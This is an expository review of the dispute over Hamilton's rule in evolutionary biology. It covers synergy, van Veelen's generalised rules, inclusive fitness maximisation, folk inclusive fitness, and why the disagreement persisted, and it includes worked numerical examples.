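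The same referee doubted that the new rules would be practical. Field biologists can rarely estimate all the quantities in the classical rule, and modellers who already use population genetics may see no need to separate their results into these terms. Van Veelen replied that modellers should do so, because otherwise they risk misdescribing what selection favours and why. The doubt is reasonable for formulas with many terms, but Queller's rule requires only one more payoff than the classical rule. Even so, detecting an interaction usually takes more data than detecting a simple effect.

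Van Veelen and the referee also disagreed about history. Van Veelen thinks that biologists abandoned Queller's rule almost at once because of Grafen's 1985 reply. The referee preferred the phrase "relative neglect", because several theorists had used extra terms. Marshall, for example, defended Queller's rule in a comment on van Veelen's work. In his reply, *A rule is not a rule if it changes* (2011), van Veelen described the rule as general for games with two players and two strategies. He also rejects Grafen's description of B and C as average effects on individuals' fitness, and Okasha and Martens's calculation of C supports him.

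The second referee largely agreed with the conclusions but objected to the idea that a real population has a "true" model. In the referee's view, statistics can only show whether the data justify a particular formula. The referee also distinguished descriptive statistics, which summarise the population at hand, from inferential statistics, which support conclusions beyond it. B and C are harmless as descriptions, but biologists who use them to predict or to identify causes must first justify the formula by the usual statistical standards.

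Van Veelen answered differently for models and for data. In a theoretical model, the theorist has written down the fitness formula, so they know which one is true and have no excuse for replacing it with another. With data, the process that produced them is unknown, and he argued that all of classical statistics involves reasoning about such a process. In his view, biologists should have as much confidence in a rule as in the formula behind it, so data that do not favour any formula do not favour any rule.

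This answer works well for models but less well for real animals, because a short formula is unlikely to describe their fitness exactly. Any rule that biologists can use will probably leave something out, and its coefficients will drift at least slightly. The family of rules therefore helps biologists compare descriptions of a trait, but it may not contain a single correct one. Van Veelen allows for this in his reply, accepting that researchers may disagree about whether to include a small effect, or even about whether formulas of this type are suitable.

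A formula can also fit well without identifying causes, as the example of the hanger-on showed. The new rules solve the problem of missing terms, but they do not replace observations and experiments.

The third referee of *The general version of Hamilton's rule* wrote that van Veelen had mistaken the classical rule for a linear approximation and was trying to improve "a result that is already exactly correct". In his published response, van Veelen said that the referee had confused two meanings of "general". The classical rule is general because it gives the right direction of selection in every population, whereas his family of rules is general because it allows a choice of formulas. He had repeatedly stated that the classical rule is always right and had never called it an approximation. The second referee agreed with him about this, and the third did not comment on the revised paper.

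A better argument for the classical rule is that it divides selection into direct and indirect parts. The d in Queller's rule fits into neither part because the two animals produce it jointly. Queller observes that biologists classify such effects inconsistently, usually counting greenbeard effects as indirect and other frequency-dependent effects as direct. He prefers to give them a separate term because it represents the causes better, but he still regards the genetic form of the classical rule as always valid. Someone can therefore accept all of van Veelen's algebra and still use the classical rule when dividing selection into two parts is more useful than having constant coefficients.

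Queller also has a practical reason for the extra term, which applies when biologists use behaviour instead of gene scores as the predictor. Suppose many genes influence cooperation, so that some cooperators have more of them than others. If partners are sometimes relatives, the cooperators with the most such genes will tend to have cooperating partners and so receive the benefit of synergy more often. A formula without a synergy term leaves this benefit in the residual, which is then correlated with the genes, and the proof fails. The extra term can then affect whether the rule is correct, as well as how informative it is.

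### An earlier rule for bacteria

The third referee added that the idea was not new, since Smith, Van Dyken and Zee had already extended Hamilton's rule with additional terms in their 2010 study of *Myxococcus xanthus*. Van Veelen supports their aim but argues that their rule addresses a different complication. They looked for curves in the relationship between fitness and the share of cooperators, but synergy between pairs does not produce such curves. In the synergy game, cooperators average 1.5 + 1.5f offspring and non-cooperators average 2 + 0.75f. Both are straight lines. If effects were additive, the lines would also be parallel, but synergy gives them different slopes, so they can cross.

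Curves are more likely when animals or cells interact in large groups, as these bacteria do. But van Veelen doubts that most of the curvature in this experiment came from cooperation. Smith and colleagues measured the factor by which each population multiplied. They could instead have used its growth rate, the logarithm of that factor. The choice hardly matters when differences in fitness are small. In this experiment the differences were large, and lines that curve steeply on the first scale are nearly straight on the second. He adds that the experimenters estimated more coefficients than their six mixtures of bacteria could support.

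In 2013 he and several colleagues suggested that researchers who used growth rates would not need a generalised rule for these data. He now considers this wrong, because the lines are nearly straight but far from parallel, so the classical rule still leaves out an interaction. The slopes suggest negative synergy, which could maintain a mixture of cooperators and non-cooperators even without relatedness. Researchers evidently have to decide how to measure fitness before asking which rule applies.

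### Can the new rules predict?

Benjamin Allen, a mathematician who had co-written several of the earlier criticisms with Nowak, wrote a commentary on the work for *eLife*, titled *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025). He describes a case where help from a partner increases an animal's number of offspring up to a point, after which more help reduces it. A straight line fitted to such data gives a "benefit" that means very little, while a formula with a q² term can show where help is most effective. Allen welcomes the new framework for making this possible, but points out that, like the linear version, it "does not predict the outcome of selection", because researchers must know the outcome before they can fit the formula.

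He is right about the generation that supplies the data, but a well-chosen formula can better predict what happens in other generations. Suppose a biologist observes the synergy game only when half the animals cooperate. Two non-cooperators have two offspring each. In a mixed pair, the cooperator has one and its partner has three, so c is 1 and b is 1. Without synergy, two cooperators would have two offspring each, but they have three, so d is also 1. If relatedness stays at 1/4, Queller's rule correctly predicts that cooperation would spread in a population with 80% cooperators. The biologist would wrongly predict a decline if she used the B and C calculated from the same animals.

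The successful prediction assumes that the payoffs and relatedness will be the same in the new population, which the algebra cannot guarantee. But a biologist can test these assumptions by observing a population with more cooperators. If cooperation declined there, at least one of them would be wrong.

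## Do organisms behave as if they maximise inclusive fitness?

Biologists who study behaviour ask questions such as how many eggs a bird should lay, or how much food a cub should leave for its sibling. They rarely track gene frequencies to answer them. Instead, they assume that natural selection has produced animals that act as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. Paternotte (2020) calls this probably the most widely believed maximisation claim in evolutionary theory.

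Hamilton's rule does not establish that organisms behave as if they maximise inclusive fitness. The rule compares one gene with an alternative. A gene that makes a bird call twice when it sees a hawk can satisfy rb > c and replace one that makes it call once, even if calling three times would be better still. The maximisation claim is that once no mutation can spread, no individual could raise its inclusive fitness by behaving differently. To prove this, a theorist must define inclusive fitness for an individual, which the regression version of the rule does not require.

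### From the average to the individual

Hamilton concluded in 1964 that organisms behave as if they maximise inclusive fitness. His central result was that selection takes a population to a state in which average inclusive fitness is as high as possible. In 2007 van Veelen found that the conclusion about individual organisms follows from this result only under a further condition, and supplied that condition.

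Even without social behaviour, selection can maximise a population's average fitness without maximising the fitness of each animal. Suppose that animals with one copy of a gene have four offspring, while those with no copies or two copies have only two. If mating is random, average fitness is highest when the gene's frequency is one half, and selection moves the population to that frequency. But half the animals then have either no copies or two copies, so they have two offspring instead of four.

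Grafen set out to connect gene frequencies directly with individual behaviour, in 2002 for ordinary fitness and in 2006 for inclusive fitness. In the first half of the 2006 argument, he starts from the Price equation and writes an individual's fitness as the sum of the effects that others have on it (its neighbour-modulated fitness). He then regroups the same effects by who causes them, and chooses values of relatedness that make the leftover term zero or very small. As a result, inclusive fitness replaces neighbour-modulated fitness as the quantity that selection acts on.

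The second half describes an imaginary decision-maker with a set of possible actions, some information and a quantity to maximise. Grafen proved links between the two halves. Broadly, selection changes gene frequencies in the direction of higher inclusive fitness, and if no feasible mutation can spread, every individual is acting as the decision-maker would.

Besides ruling out frequency dependence, the proof assumes additivity, which Grafen admitted is "not in general a realistic assumption". It also assumes that the effect of an action depends only on the actor, and not, for example, on how well the recipient can use the help, and that every individual faces the same set of problems. Lehmann and Rousset (2019), in *When do individuals maximize their inclusive fitness?*, object that these restrictions seem to exclude social interaction in any broad sense, since the quantity being maximised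 does not depend on what others do. They add that Grafen followed a single copy of a mutant gene for only one generation, so strictly speaking he did not prove maximisation, although his conclusion is correct under his assumptions.

### Two players who value each other's offspring

Game theory can account for what others do. In *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, Okasha and Martens (2016) imagine two rational players who each want to maximise their own payoff plus r times their partner's. Okasha and Martens look for the game's Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. If evolution leads to the same choices, animals behave as if they were maximising this sum.

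With additive effects, the match is exact. The birds in the first example have a cost of one offspring, a benefit of three and a relatedness of 1/2. If both help, each gains two offspring and counts its partner's two at half, so it scores 3. If only its partner helps, a bird gains three and its partner loses one, so the bird scores 2.5. Helping raises a bird's score by 0.5 whatever its partner does. This difference is exactly rb − c, so rational players will help under the same condition that makes a gene for helping spread.

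Okasha and Martens found that the match can fail when there is synergy. *The Strategic Reference Gene* (Fromhage and Jennions, 2019) gives an extreme example of negative synergy between full siblings. If only one sibling helps, it loses one offspring and the other gains ten. If both help, they interfere with each other so badly that neither gains the ten, and each has one fewer offspring than if neither had helped.

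| Effects | Choice | Score if partner helps | Score if partner does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Help | 3 | 0.5 |
| Additive | Do not help | 2.5 | 0 |
| Interference | Help | −1.5 | 4 |
| Interference | Do not help | 9.5 | 0 |

If neither animal is helping, each could raise its score from 0 to 4 by starting to help. But a gene that always makes its bearers help cannot spread. When the gene is rare, half of its bearers have a sibling with the same gene and get nothing in return for their help. The other half help siblings that lack it. Each bearer loses one offspring, so the gene disappears and the population ends up with no animal helping, although an animal that maximised its score would start to help.

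The regression version of Hamilton's rule remains correct throughout. For the rare gene, B is 6.67 and C is 4.33, so rB is 3.33. This is less than C, so under the rule the gene declines. One can therefore accept that the regression version always holds and still reject the maximisation claim.

Okasha and Martens also discuss a different score, proposed by Grafen in 1979. It is the payoff an individual would expect if its partner copied its choice with probability r and otherwise did what the partner is actually doing. In the interference example, when the partner does not help, this score is −1 for helping and 0 for not helping, so it correctly predicts that nobody helps. With additive effects, maximising this score leads to the same choices as maximising the inclusive fitness score, so even when the maximisation claim is true, inclusive fitness is not the only quantity that animals appear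 to maximise.

### Genes that act only some of the time

Levin and Grafen (2021), in *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness*, reply that Okasha and Martens did not test Hamilton's quantity. Okasha and Martens used an animal's own payoff plus r times its partner's whole payoff, which includes offspring the animal did nothing to produce. Levin and Grafen replace the partner's whole payoff with the difference the animal makes to it, compared with behaving like the rest of the population.

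This correction does not explain the mismatch. The two scores differ by r times what the partner would get anyway. That amount is the same whatever the animal chooses, so both scores always rank its choices in the same order. Okasha and Martens had made a similar point about their own score. They acknowledged that it counts some offspring twice but showed that this does not matter in their game.

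Levin and Grafen's other change, the one that matters, is to allow genes that alter how often an animal does something, as well as genes that make it always or never do it. In the interference example, a gene could make its bearers help only rarely. Two siblings with the gene will hardly ever help at the same time, so they almost never interfere with each other. Each time, the helper loses one offspring and its sibling gains ten, which count as five after weighting by relatedness, so the gene spreads.

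If every animal helps with probability z, an animal that helps slightly more loses 1 + 10z offspring per unit of extra help, and its sibling gains 10 − 10z. The sibling's offspring count half, so this process ends when half the sibling's gain equals the animal's loss, at z = 4/15, or about 27%. At that point no animal can improve its inclusive fitness score by helping more or less often. Whether the maximisation claim holds for these siblings and payoffs therefore depends on which mutations are possible.

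Fromhage and Jennions think that suitable mutations will nearly always arise eventually. Their examples include genes that act rarely and a gene for helping only a younger sibling, which prevents two siblings from helping each other at once. Levin and Grafen expect the same but describe parts of their case as intuition that still needs mathematical proof. It seems more likely that evolution can adjust how often a behaviour occurs than that the behaviour must occur always or never.

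Positive synergy causes a different difficulty. Suppose an animal that cooperates loses one offspring and gives its partner one, relatedness is 1/4, and two cooperators each gain four more offspring. In a population without cooperation, an animal that cooperated alone would lose one offspring, and its partner's gain would count as a quarter of one, so every animal is already maximising its inclusive fitness. But a gene for always cooperating can invade, because a quarter of its bearers meet another bearer and gain a net four offspring each, while the rest lose one. Fromhage and Jennions accept that maximisation is necessary but not sufficient for a population to be stable.

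### Weak selection and the individual's own score

Lehmann and Rousset study populations with different classes of individual, such as queens and workers. They find that when no mutation can invade, individuals in each class maximise a suitable version of inclusive fitness, however strong selection is. This version counts the effects that bearers of a gene in that class have on other animals' offspring as well as their own, so it can explain the behaviour of a worker that has no offspring.

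But this version describes the average bearer of a gene rather than any particular animal. Its value depends on how often bearers live near other bearers. That frequency results from how their ancestors survived and reproduced, so an animal cannot change it by behaving differently today. If selection is weak, a new gene barely affects who its bearers live with, and theorists can treat this as fixed. Lehmann and Rousset prove that under these conditions each individual appears to maximise its own inclusive fitness, as long as the others do too.

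They defend the assumption of weak selection by comparing it to Newtonian mechanics, an approximation accurate enough to land people on the Moon. Approximations can be valuable, but engineers knew how small the errors in Newtonian mechanics were. Biologists rarely know how strongly selection acted on a behaviour while it was evolving.

The proof also affects how to interpret field studies. If a population is close to a state that no mutation can invade, a small change in behaviour should have a value of rb − c near zero, not one that is reliably positive. Bourke's review found only a weak tendency towards positive values. Lehmann and Rousset suggest that this could indicate populations near equilibrium rather than poor support for kin selection. They recommend measuring rb by itself, since it shows how much relatedness contributes to selection even when costs and benefits balance.

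### An approximation that biologists can use

Levin and Grafen conceded the exceptions two years before their reply to Okasha and Martens. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, they accept that an animal's number of offspring predicts changes in gene frequency in more mathematical models than inclusive fitness does, and that synergy makes it unclear how to define inclusive fitness.

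They argue in defence that offspring number cannot replace inclusive fitness here, because it depends partly on the neighbours' genes, which an animal cannot choose. They compare using offspring number to explaining an animal's design by its membership of a group of four, when the animal can control only its tendency to join groups.

Offspring number is also hard to use in the field without knowing the animals' genes. Suppose one animal in each group has a chance to help another. Helpers have fewer offspring as a result, so a biologist who compares them with everyone else will conclude that selection opposes helping. But the relatives that received the help often carry the gene for helping too, and the biologist counts them as non-helpers because they had no chance to help. With inclusive fitness, the biologist needs to know only how related the two animals are and how the act affects each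 of them.

This is a strong argument for using inclusive fitness as a working assumption, which is how Levin and Grafen describe it. They think biologists usually cannot test whether animals maximise it, because the test would need the same genetic information that biologists are trying to do without. They warn that the approximation may give the wrong answer if relatives often show the same unusual behaviour on the same occasion and its effects are far from additive. They suspect this is most likely in bacteria, where a single gene more often controls a whole behaviour.

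They also argue that if inclusive fitness does not apply, there can be no general principle of social behaviour. That may be true, but it would be a reason to want the approximation to hold, not evidence that it does.

### Folk inclusive fitness

Fromhage and Jennions keep the maximisation claim but change the quantity being maximised. They start from a puzzle about animals that can breed only in pairs, with one breeder and one helper. The first animal to arrive chooses its role, and the second takes the other. Each pair has two offspring. Hamilton's wording requires us to exclude any offspring that an animal has due to others' help. The breeder therefore scores zero, because it would have had no offspring without help, while the helper scores 2r. Animals should therefore prefer to help, even though breeders pass on more of their genes.

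Their solution is to count all of an animal's offspring, including those it owes to help. Its "folk inclusive fitness" is that number plus its effects on how many offspring its relatives have, weighted by relatedness (r). The breeder now scores 2 and the helper still scores 2r, so breeding is better unless the two are clones. They chose the name because textbooks and teachers often define inclusive fitness this way, even though theorists have long called that definition a mistake.

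Fromhage and Jennions justify folk inclusive fitness by considering what would benefit most of an animal's genes over a long period. A gene on a father's Y chromosome passes only to his sons. It could spread by making him kill his daughters to feed his sons, but genes on his other chromosomes would then leave fewer copies, and any mutation among them that stopped the killing would spread. Fromhage and Jennions therefore judge behaviour by its effect on an imaginary gene that is rare, is inherited in the normal way and hardly ever influences behaviour. Animals that maximise folk inclusive fitness leave the most copies of such a gene.

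Fromhage, Jennions and two other biologists developed the idea further in *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution* (2024). They argue that a measure of fitness should focus on what an individual causes, because selection tends to shape organisms according to their causal properties.

### Does it count help twice?

In November 2026, Wild and West replied in detail in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*. They mainly object that the folk measure counts the same help twice, once when an animal gives it and again when a relative receives it. Suppose a gene makes animals give up c offspring so that their full siblings have b more in total. Half of a bearer's siblings also have the gene, so on average the bearer receives b/2 in help and its own offspring change by b/2 − c. The folk measure then adds the help that the bearer gives, which is worth another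 b/2. The total is b − c, which implies that the gene spreads if b > c, but the correct condition is b/2 > c. If c is 1 and b is 1.5, the folk measure predicts that helping will spread when it will actually decline.

Fromhage and Jennions had seen this problem and proposed a correction. They compare an animal's score with what it would have been if that animal alone had not helped, rather than comparing animals that have the gene with animals that do not. The animal receives b/2 from its siblings in both cases, so that amount cancels, leaving b/2 − c.

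Wild and West reply that the correction leads back to inclusive fitness, so biologists gain nothing by adding the extra offspring and then subtracting them. This is right for additive effects, and Fromhage and Jennions say that the same behaviour then maximises both quantities. But it also means that the wrong condition, b > c, comes from a comparison that Fromhage and Jennions had told readers not to make.

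Fromhage and Jennions also argue that double counting is negligible when a gene rarely influences behaviour, but Wild and West disagree. Each side is right about a different comparison. If a rare gene makes its bearers help a full sibling 1% of the time, an animal that is helping now has only about a 0.5% chance of being helped by its sibling in return, so the help it receives hardly affects its score. But bearers on average, whether or not they are helping now, give help 1% of the time and receive it 0.5% of the time. Since the folk measure counts help given at half value, help given and help received add equally to the score, and the double counting is as bad as before.

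### What should be removed?

Wild and West argue that the breeding puzzle was never a problem. In their account, inclusive fitness keeps average social effects and removes only those that differ from the population average, because these tend to come from relatives with the same unusual gene. An animal that becomes more likely to help than others loses two offspring for each unit of extra helping and gives its partner two, so its inclusive fitness changes by −2 + 2r. This is negative unless r is 1, so the animal should prefer to breed.

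They use a model of dispersal to show why the average effects must stay. Young animals either remain in their group and compete for a place in it, or leave and risk dying on the way to another. Suppose half of them leave and a fifth of those die. An animal that leaves loses a fifth of its expected reproductive success, but it also frees space in its old group. Natives make up 56% of the competitors there and immigrants the rest, so 56% of the benefit goes to possible relatives. Selection favours more dispersal if 0.56r > 0.2, where r is relatedness, so r must exceed 0.36. Without the correction, the folk measure would put the threshold at 0.18. Removing all social effects would also remove the competition that the model is meant to describe.

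The example supports Wild and West's description of how theorists use inclusive fitness, but it is less convincing as evidence that Fromhage and Jennions misread the definition. Hamilton's words refer to everything due to an individual's social environment, with no exception for average effects. Levin and Grafen changed the baseline for comparison from a non-social animal to the usual behaviour, and called this a "helpful correction" to his verbal definition. If the definition needed correcting, Fromhage and Jennions probably did not misread it.

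### The termite queen

In the most social termites, a queen cannot reproduce without her workers. By Wild and West's account, Fromhage and colleagues argue that all her offspring are therefore due to her social environment. If we exclude those offspring from her inclusive fitness, it is zero, and the workers get the credit for the whole colony. Selection should then never favour becoming a queen, which is absurd because only queens reproduce.

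Wild and West answer by imagining a queen and a worker exchanging roles. Let f be the number of offspring a queen can have with help, and r the relatedness between the two. The queen would lose f offspring and gain rf by helping the worker have the same number. The worker would gain f and lose rf. Unless they are clones, the exchange makes the queen worse off and the worker better off, so inclusive fitness correctly favours being the queen.

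They reach a similar conclusion by dividing the benefit of each worker's help equally between that worker and the queen. In a colony with N workers, the queen receives N shares and each worker receives one. Some termite colonies have more than a million workers, so a worker's inclusive fitness in such a colony would be less than a millionth of the queen's.

The exchange of roles is the better argument, because it compares two possible lives without deciding who produced which offspring. The equal division requires that decision, which Nowak and colleagues said nobody could make for a task that needs several animals. Wild and West justify the equal division with a model of synergy between pairs, in which half of the extra benefit reduces the cost of cooperating and half increases the benefit to the partner, but they derived that result by assuming weak selection.

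Wild and West defend the assumption of weak selection, although a difference of a million to one between queens and workers seems to contradict it. They respond that termite castes probably evolved through many small steps from ancestors that were much more alike, and that mutations tend to have small effects when a population is near its optimum. They also assume that gene effects add together. Fromhage and colleagues had presented the folk measure as not requiring weak selection, but Wild and West re-examined a 2021 model that used it and found that the model also assumed weak selection. When they applied ordinary inclusive fitness to that model, it gave the same prediction as the corrected folk measure.

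## Which parts of the dispute were settled, and why did the rest last?

Biologists have settled most of the mathematics of Hamilton's rule, but they still argue about the rule. In 2019 Woodford wrote that a definitive consensus had yet to emerge. In 2025 one referee of *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* predicted that the paper "will not change minds".

### What both sides accept

Agreement is most convincing when it comes from someone whose own side gains nothing by it. Five claims meet this standard.

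| Claim | Who accepts it, despite their general position |
|---|---|
| The regression version always gives the right direction of selection | Van Veelen, a critic, in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule* |
| The payoff version can fail when effects do not add up | Gardner, West and Barton, who defend the regression version |
| Relatedness affects which social traits spread | Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, in their 2011 reply to critics |
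| Without additivity, it is unclear how to define an individual's inclusive fitness | Grafen, a leading defender of inclusive fitness |
| The regression version does not predict the outcome of selection | Birch, who defends it for other purposes |

A computer could check the proof of the regression version line by line, but that would settle the proof's validity and not its scope.

Nobody seriously disputes the mathematics of the weak-selection version either, but critics question its assumption that competing animals in nature behave almost alike.

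### What they still dispute

Biologists still disagree about which condition should be called "Hamilton's rule", and no calculation can settle this. The choice matters because a biologist who reads that Hamilton's rule always holds may wrongly assume that it holds for the fixed payoffs in her own model.

The parties also disagree, though less than before, about whether the regression coefficients B and C are really a benefit and a cost. Wild and West still use those words, but explain that they assume a causal link between social behaviour and reproduction and use regression to model it, not to infer it. This answers the complaint that defenders confuse correlation with causation, but not the complaint that, with synergy, C can differ from what an animal would lose by adopting the behaviour.

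The third open question is whether biologists should assume that animals behave as if they maximise inclusive fitness. According to Wild and West, the idea that selection makes organisms look designed to maximise fitness is "incredibly useful". Allen and colleagues denied that anyone needs a universal design principle to understand social behaviour. Birch's intermediate position depends on how complex adaptations arise.

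He starts from R. A. Fisher's comparison of evolution to focusing a microscope. Someone who turns the knob slightly in a random direction has about an even chance of improving the focus, but a large turn will probably overshoot. Fisher concluded that adaptations arise mainly through mutations with tiny effects, which is also when inclusive fitness works best as an approximation. The geneticist Motoo Kimura objected that chance often eliminates mutations with small benefits, so the successful ones tend to be larger. H. Allen Orr later found that both were partly right, because early improvements tend to be larger than Fisher thought but become smaller as a population approaches its optimum.

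Birch argues that inclusive fitness provides a constant standard for judging improvements, provided they are small. Suppose selection first makes an animal better at feeding itself, then makes it give more help to relatives, and finally lets it give that help while losing fewer offspring of its own. The animal's own number of offspring falls during the second stage, so it cannot be the standard throughout, but its inclusive fitness rises in all three. Birch treats the claim that animals maximise inclusive fitness as a conjecture that may hold in some populations and not in others, since genetic details or a changing environment may stop the process before it reaches the maximum. This seems the most defensible position, because it leaves the question to evidence about particular traits.

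### One name for several statements

Three different rules share a name, as Birch and Okasha emphasise. The resulting misunderstandings explain the exchange of 2010 and 2011 well, but not why the two sides kept disagreeing after the confusion was cleared up. Queller and Grafen were already arguing about how to define b and c in 1985. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson specified which version they meant in March 2011, and Birch and Okasha set out all three in 2015. If the shared name were the main cause, the dispute should have faded by then, but it continued for another decade among people who knew the difference.

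### Two ways of simplifying nature

*The Debate over Inclusive Fitness as a Debate over Methodologies* (Rubin, 2018) traces much of the dispute to two different habits of modelling, abstraction and idealisation. An abstract description leaves out details but remains literally true. The Price equation, for example, leaves out how genes produce behaviour. An idealised model includes assumptions known to be false, such as an infinite population, because they make the model simple enough to solve.

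Supporters of inclusive fitness often work in quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degrees, such as height, and they favour abstraction. Critics tend to prefer population genetics and evolutionary game theory, which rely on idealisation. Results in those fields are never true of every population, so people trained in them are suspicious of claims of complete generality. They also expect a model to follow a population through time, which an abstract equation cannot do by itself.

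Rubin tested the critics' objections by using inclusive fitness in one of their preferred frameworks, the replicator dynamics. In this model, a type's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its current share multiplied by the difference between its fitness and the average fitness. With two types, the rate depends on the difference between their fitnesses. If animals interact in pairs and effects are additive, that difference is rb − c whether one calculates inclusive fitness or neighbour-modulated fitness. The two methods therefore give the same speed of evolution as well as the same direction.

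Her example uses pairs of siblings with a single parent. Each sibling inherits the parent's type unless a mutation switches it, which happens 10% of the time. Altruism lowers the altruist's fitness by 10 and raises its sibling's by 18, so selection is strong. Relatedness is 0.64 when half the parents are altruists. It falls to zero when all the parents are of one type, because the other type then arises only by mutation, and a mutant's sibling is no more likely than anyone else to be a mutant.

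Altruism is favoured only if r is above 10/18 (about 0.56), which happens when roughly 23% to 77% of the parents are altruists. With mutation, the population settles at about 1% or 75% altruists, depending on where it starts.

The example refutes Nowak and colleagues' claim that inclusive fitness cannot be defined unless selection is vanishingly weak. It also shows that inclusive fitness can be part of a model that follows a population through time. Rubin adds that it gives a simple explanation of why altruists do not take over, namely that relatedness drops as they become more common.

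However, her model assumes additivity, and the hardest disagreements are about synergy. The modelling traditions also overlap. For example, Hamilton's 1964 model came from population genetics. Differences in method explain the objections about weak selection and long-term prediction better than they explain the argument over what B and C mean.

### Relatedness under other names

Some theorists say that altruism can evolve without kin selection. Kay, Keller and Lehmann (2020) argue in *The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery of the role of relatedness* that this idea has survived because researchers keep building relatedness into their models without recognising it.

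One literature survey took the first 100 Google Scholar results for "evolution of cooperation" and the first 100 for "evolution of altruism", which gave 195 different papers. Of these, 119 contained a formal evolutionary model, and altruism evolved in 89 of them. Relatedness was credited in 46 of those 89 papers. The other 43 proposed another explanation, such as "network reciprocity" or "social viscosity", and 17 of them denied that relatedness was present or important.

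Kay and colleagues then found that reproduction and interaction were local in all 43 models, so relatives met more often than they would by chance. This was often hard to see because of the vocabulary used. In one model, a "player" tries to impose its "strategy" on a neighbour, and is more likely to succeed if its own payoff is higher. In biological terms, an animal dies and the clonal offspring of a successful neighbour tends to replace it.

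Kay and colleagues' definitions guaranteed that they would find relatedness, in the statistical sense, in all 43 models. They define b and c as average effects on lifetime fitness, as in the regression version, and call a behaviour altruistic only if both are positive. Such a behaviour can spread only if rb is greater than c, which requires r to be positive. Their more informative finding is that this relatedness had an ordinary source, shared ancestry among neighbours, and that in nearly half the cases the modellers had attributed the altruism to something else.

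The best-known alternative is Nowak's "spatial selection". Kay and colleagues describe how his models changed. In the earliest, from the 1990s, reproduction involved no chance, so a single altruist among selfish neighbours always died out and the simulations had to start with several altruists. Later models added chance, which let relatives build up in one place. By 2006 his models shared the assumptions of existing kin selection models, and Hamilton's rule gave identical results.

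Kay and colleagues accept that space affects altruism, but object to treating it as an alternative to relatedness. The same spatial arrangement can help altruism by keeping relatives together, or hinder it by making them compete. They also point out that biologists know how mating habits, migration and group size change relatedness, and can therefore make predictions for real species, while a model that refers only to space gives less guidance.

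They suggest three reasons for the repeated rediscovery. Many of the modellers were physicists, economists or mathematicians who knew little about genetics. Biologists found Hamilton's rule so obvious that they neglected formal proofs, and took four decades to connect it rigorously with evolutionary game theory. Finally, some authors avoided the existing literature because reading it would take time and limit their claims to originality. The last reason is speculative, since a survey of models cannot show why people built them or what they chose not to read.

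Rediscovery helps explain why people still argue about whether altruism requires relatedness, but it does not explain the dispute over the regression version, whose main critics know and cite the earlier work.

### Camps, signatures and an announcement

The dispute was also personal. Scientific American's *The Good Fight* described prominent scientists in a "bitter struggle". Jerry Coyne, who had signed the 2011 letter, welcomed the survey by Kay and colleagues and wrote "Nowak is wrong" in *How does altruism evolve?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020). Woodford took the number of scientists who rejected the 2010 paper as a sign of how strong a reaction it had provoked and how central Hamilton's theory remained.

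Rivalry may have made the dispute harder to end, but did not start it. Queller and Grafen already disagreed about synergy a quarter of a century before the letter. The letter's signatures had no bearing on the mathematics and could not settle what its terms mean.

In September 2025, the University of Amsterdam said van Veelen's family of rules had resolved one of the biggest theoretical disputes in evolutionary biology. Van Veelen said the result "doesn't just close the debate" but also provides a better framework for future work.

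Fourteen months later, Wild and West published their defence of inclusive fitness. They cite more than 80 works, including Queller's 1985 rule and Grafen's reply to it, but none by van Veelen, Nowak or Allen. The omission is weak evidence about how biologists received the new rules, because Wild and West were answering a different challenge, from Fromhage and his colleagues. But they wrote that inclusive fitness reliably predicts changes in gene frequency when there is synergy, which is close to van Veelen's subject. The announcement was premature, though biologists may yet adopt his framework.

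### Why agreement on the equations was not enough

Van Veelen argues that the dispute lasted because defenders of the classical rule kept showing that it is correct, when they should have asked whether it is meaningful. He writes that all the members of his family of rules are correct and general, but "none of them is generally meaningful".

The 2011 letter supports this explanation, because its main reply to the critics was that the theory is general. But other defenders, including Marshall and Birch, did discuss meaning. The dispute lasted because people wanted different things from the theory. Van Veelen wants coefficients that stay the same when the population changes. Birch wants categories that apply to every population. Field biologists may want to know what an animal would gain by behaving differently. A rule can be good for one of these purposes and poor for another, so people who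 agree about the algebra can still disagree about which rule is best.

The related dispute over group selection, in which some groups contribute more offspring than others, followed the same pattern. Many theorists now accept that kin selection and group selection can be two descriptions of the same process. In *Master Class*, a conversation with Birch, the biologist David Sloan Wilson calls this a huge change. He says that when he was a student in the 1970s, authors almost had to assure readers that they were not invoking group selection, and now they almost have to acknowledge that the two are equivalent.

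Birch replied that he was still troubled by the divisions. Each side accepts that the other's description can be translated into its own, but finds that description needlessly awkward. Wilson, for example, argued that inclusive fitness obscures the fact that altruists do worse than selfish animals within every mixed group. Birch asked why a correct description should count as obscuring a fact that another makes clear.

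He also thinks both traditions stretched their terms to make their theories more general. Two animals that meet only once can count as a "group", and any genetic correlation can count as "relatedness". He would reserve "group selection" for lasting groups with clear boundaries, and "kin selection" for real relatives who share genes across the whole genome. The theories would then cover fewer cases, but biologists could use evidence to find out how much each kind of selection contributes.

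The lack of a shared purpose best explains why the dispute lasted so long. It fits the record, in which clearer definitions and new proofs reduced the number of mistakes without producing agreement.

### Fisher's fundamental theorem

Geneticists had a similar argument about a theorem of R. A. Fisher's, but they largely stopped disputing whether it was true. In 1930 Fisher stated that the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness, by which he meant the part of the variance due to the average effects of genes. He called this the fundamental theorem of natural selection and compared it to the second law of thermodynamics.

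Most readers understood the theorem to mean that natural selection always raises a population's average fitness. Theorists then found many exceptions. Average fitness can fall if an animal's success depends on how common its type is, or if genes at different places on a chromosome interact. The theorem therefore seemed either false or limited to very simple cases, such as a single gene with constant effects and random mating.

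In 1972 George Price, who derived the Price equation, argued that Fisher had meant only the part of the change in average fitness that comes from changes in gene frequencies while the average effect of each gene stays the same. Fisher attributed the rest to changes in the environment, a term he used broadly enough to include an animal's genetic surroundings.

The synergy game from earlier sections illustrates the difference. When half the animals cooperate, cooperators average 2.25 offspring and non-cooperators 2.375, so the population averages 2.3125. Each type differs from that average by 0.0625, so the variance is 0.0625², or about 0.0039. For a population with separate generations, the theorem gives an increase equal to the variance divided by average fitness, or about 0.0017.

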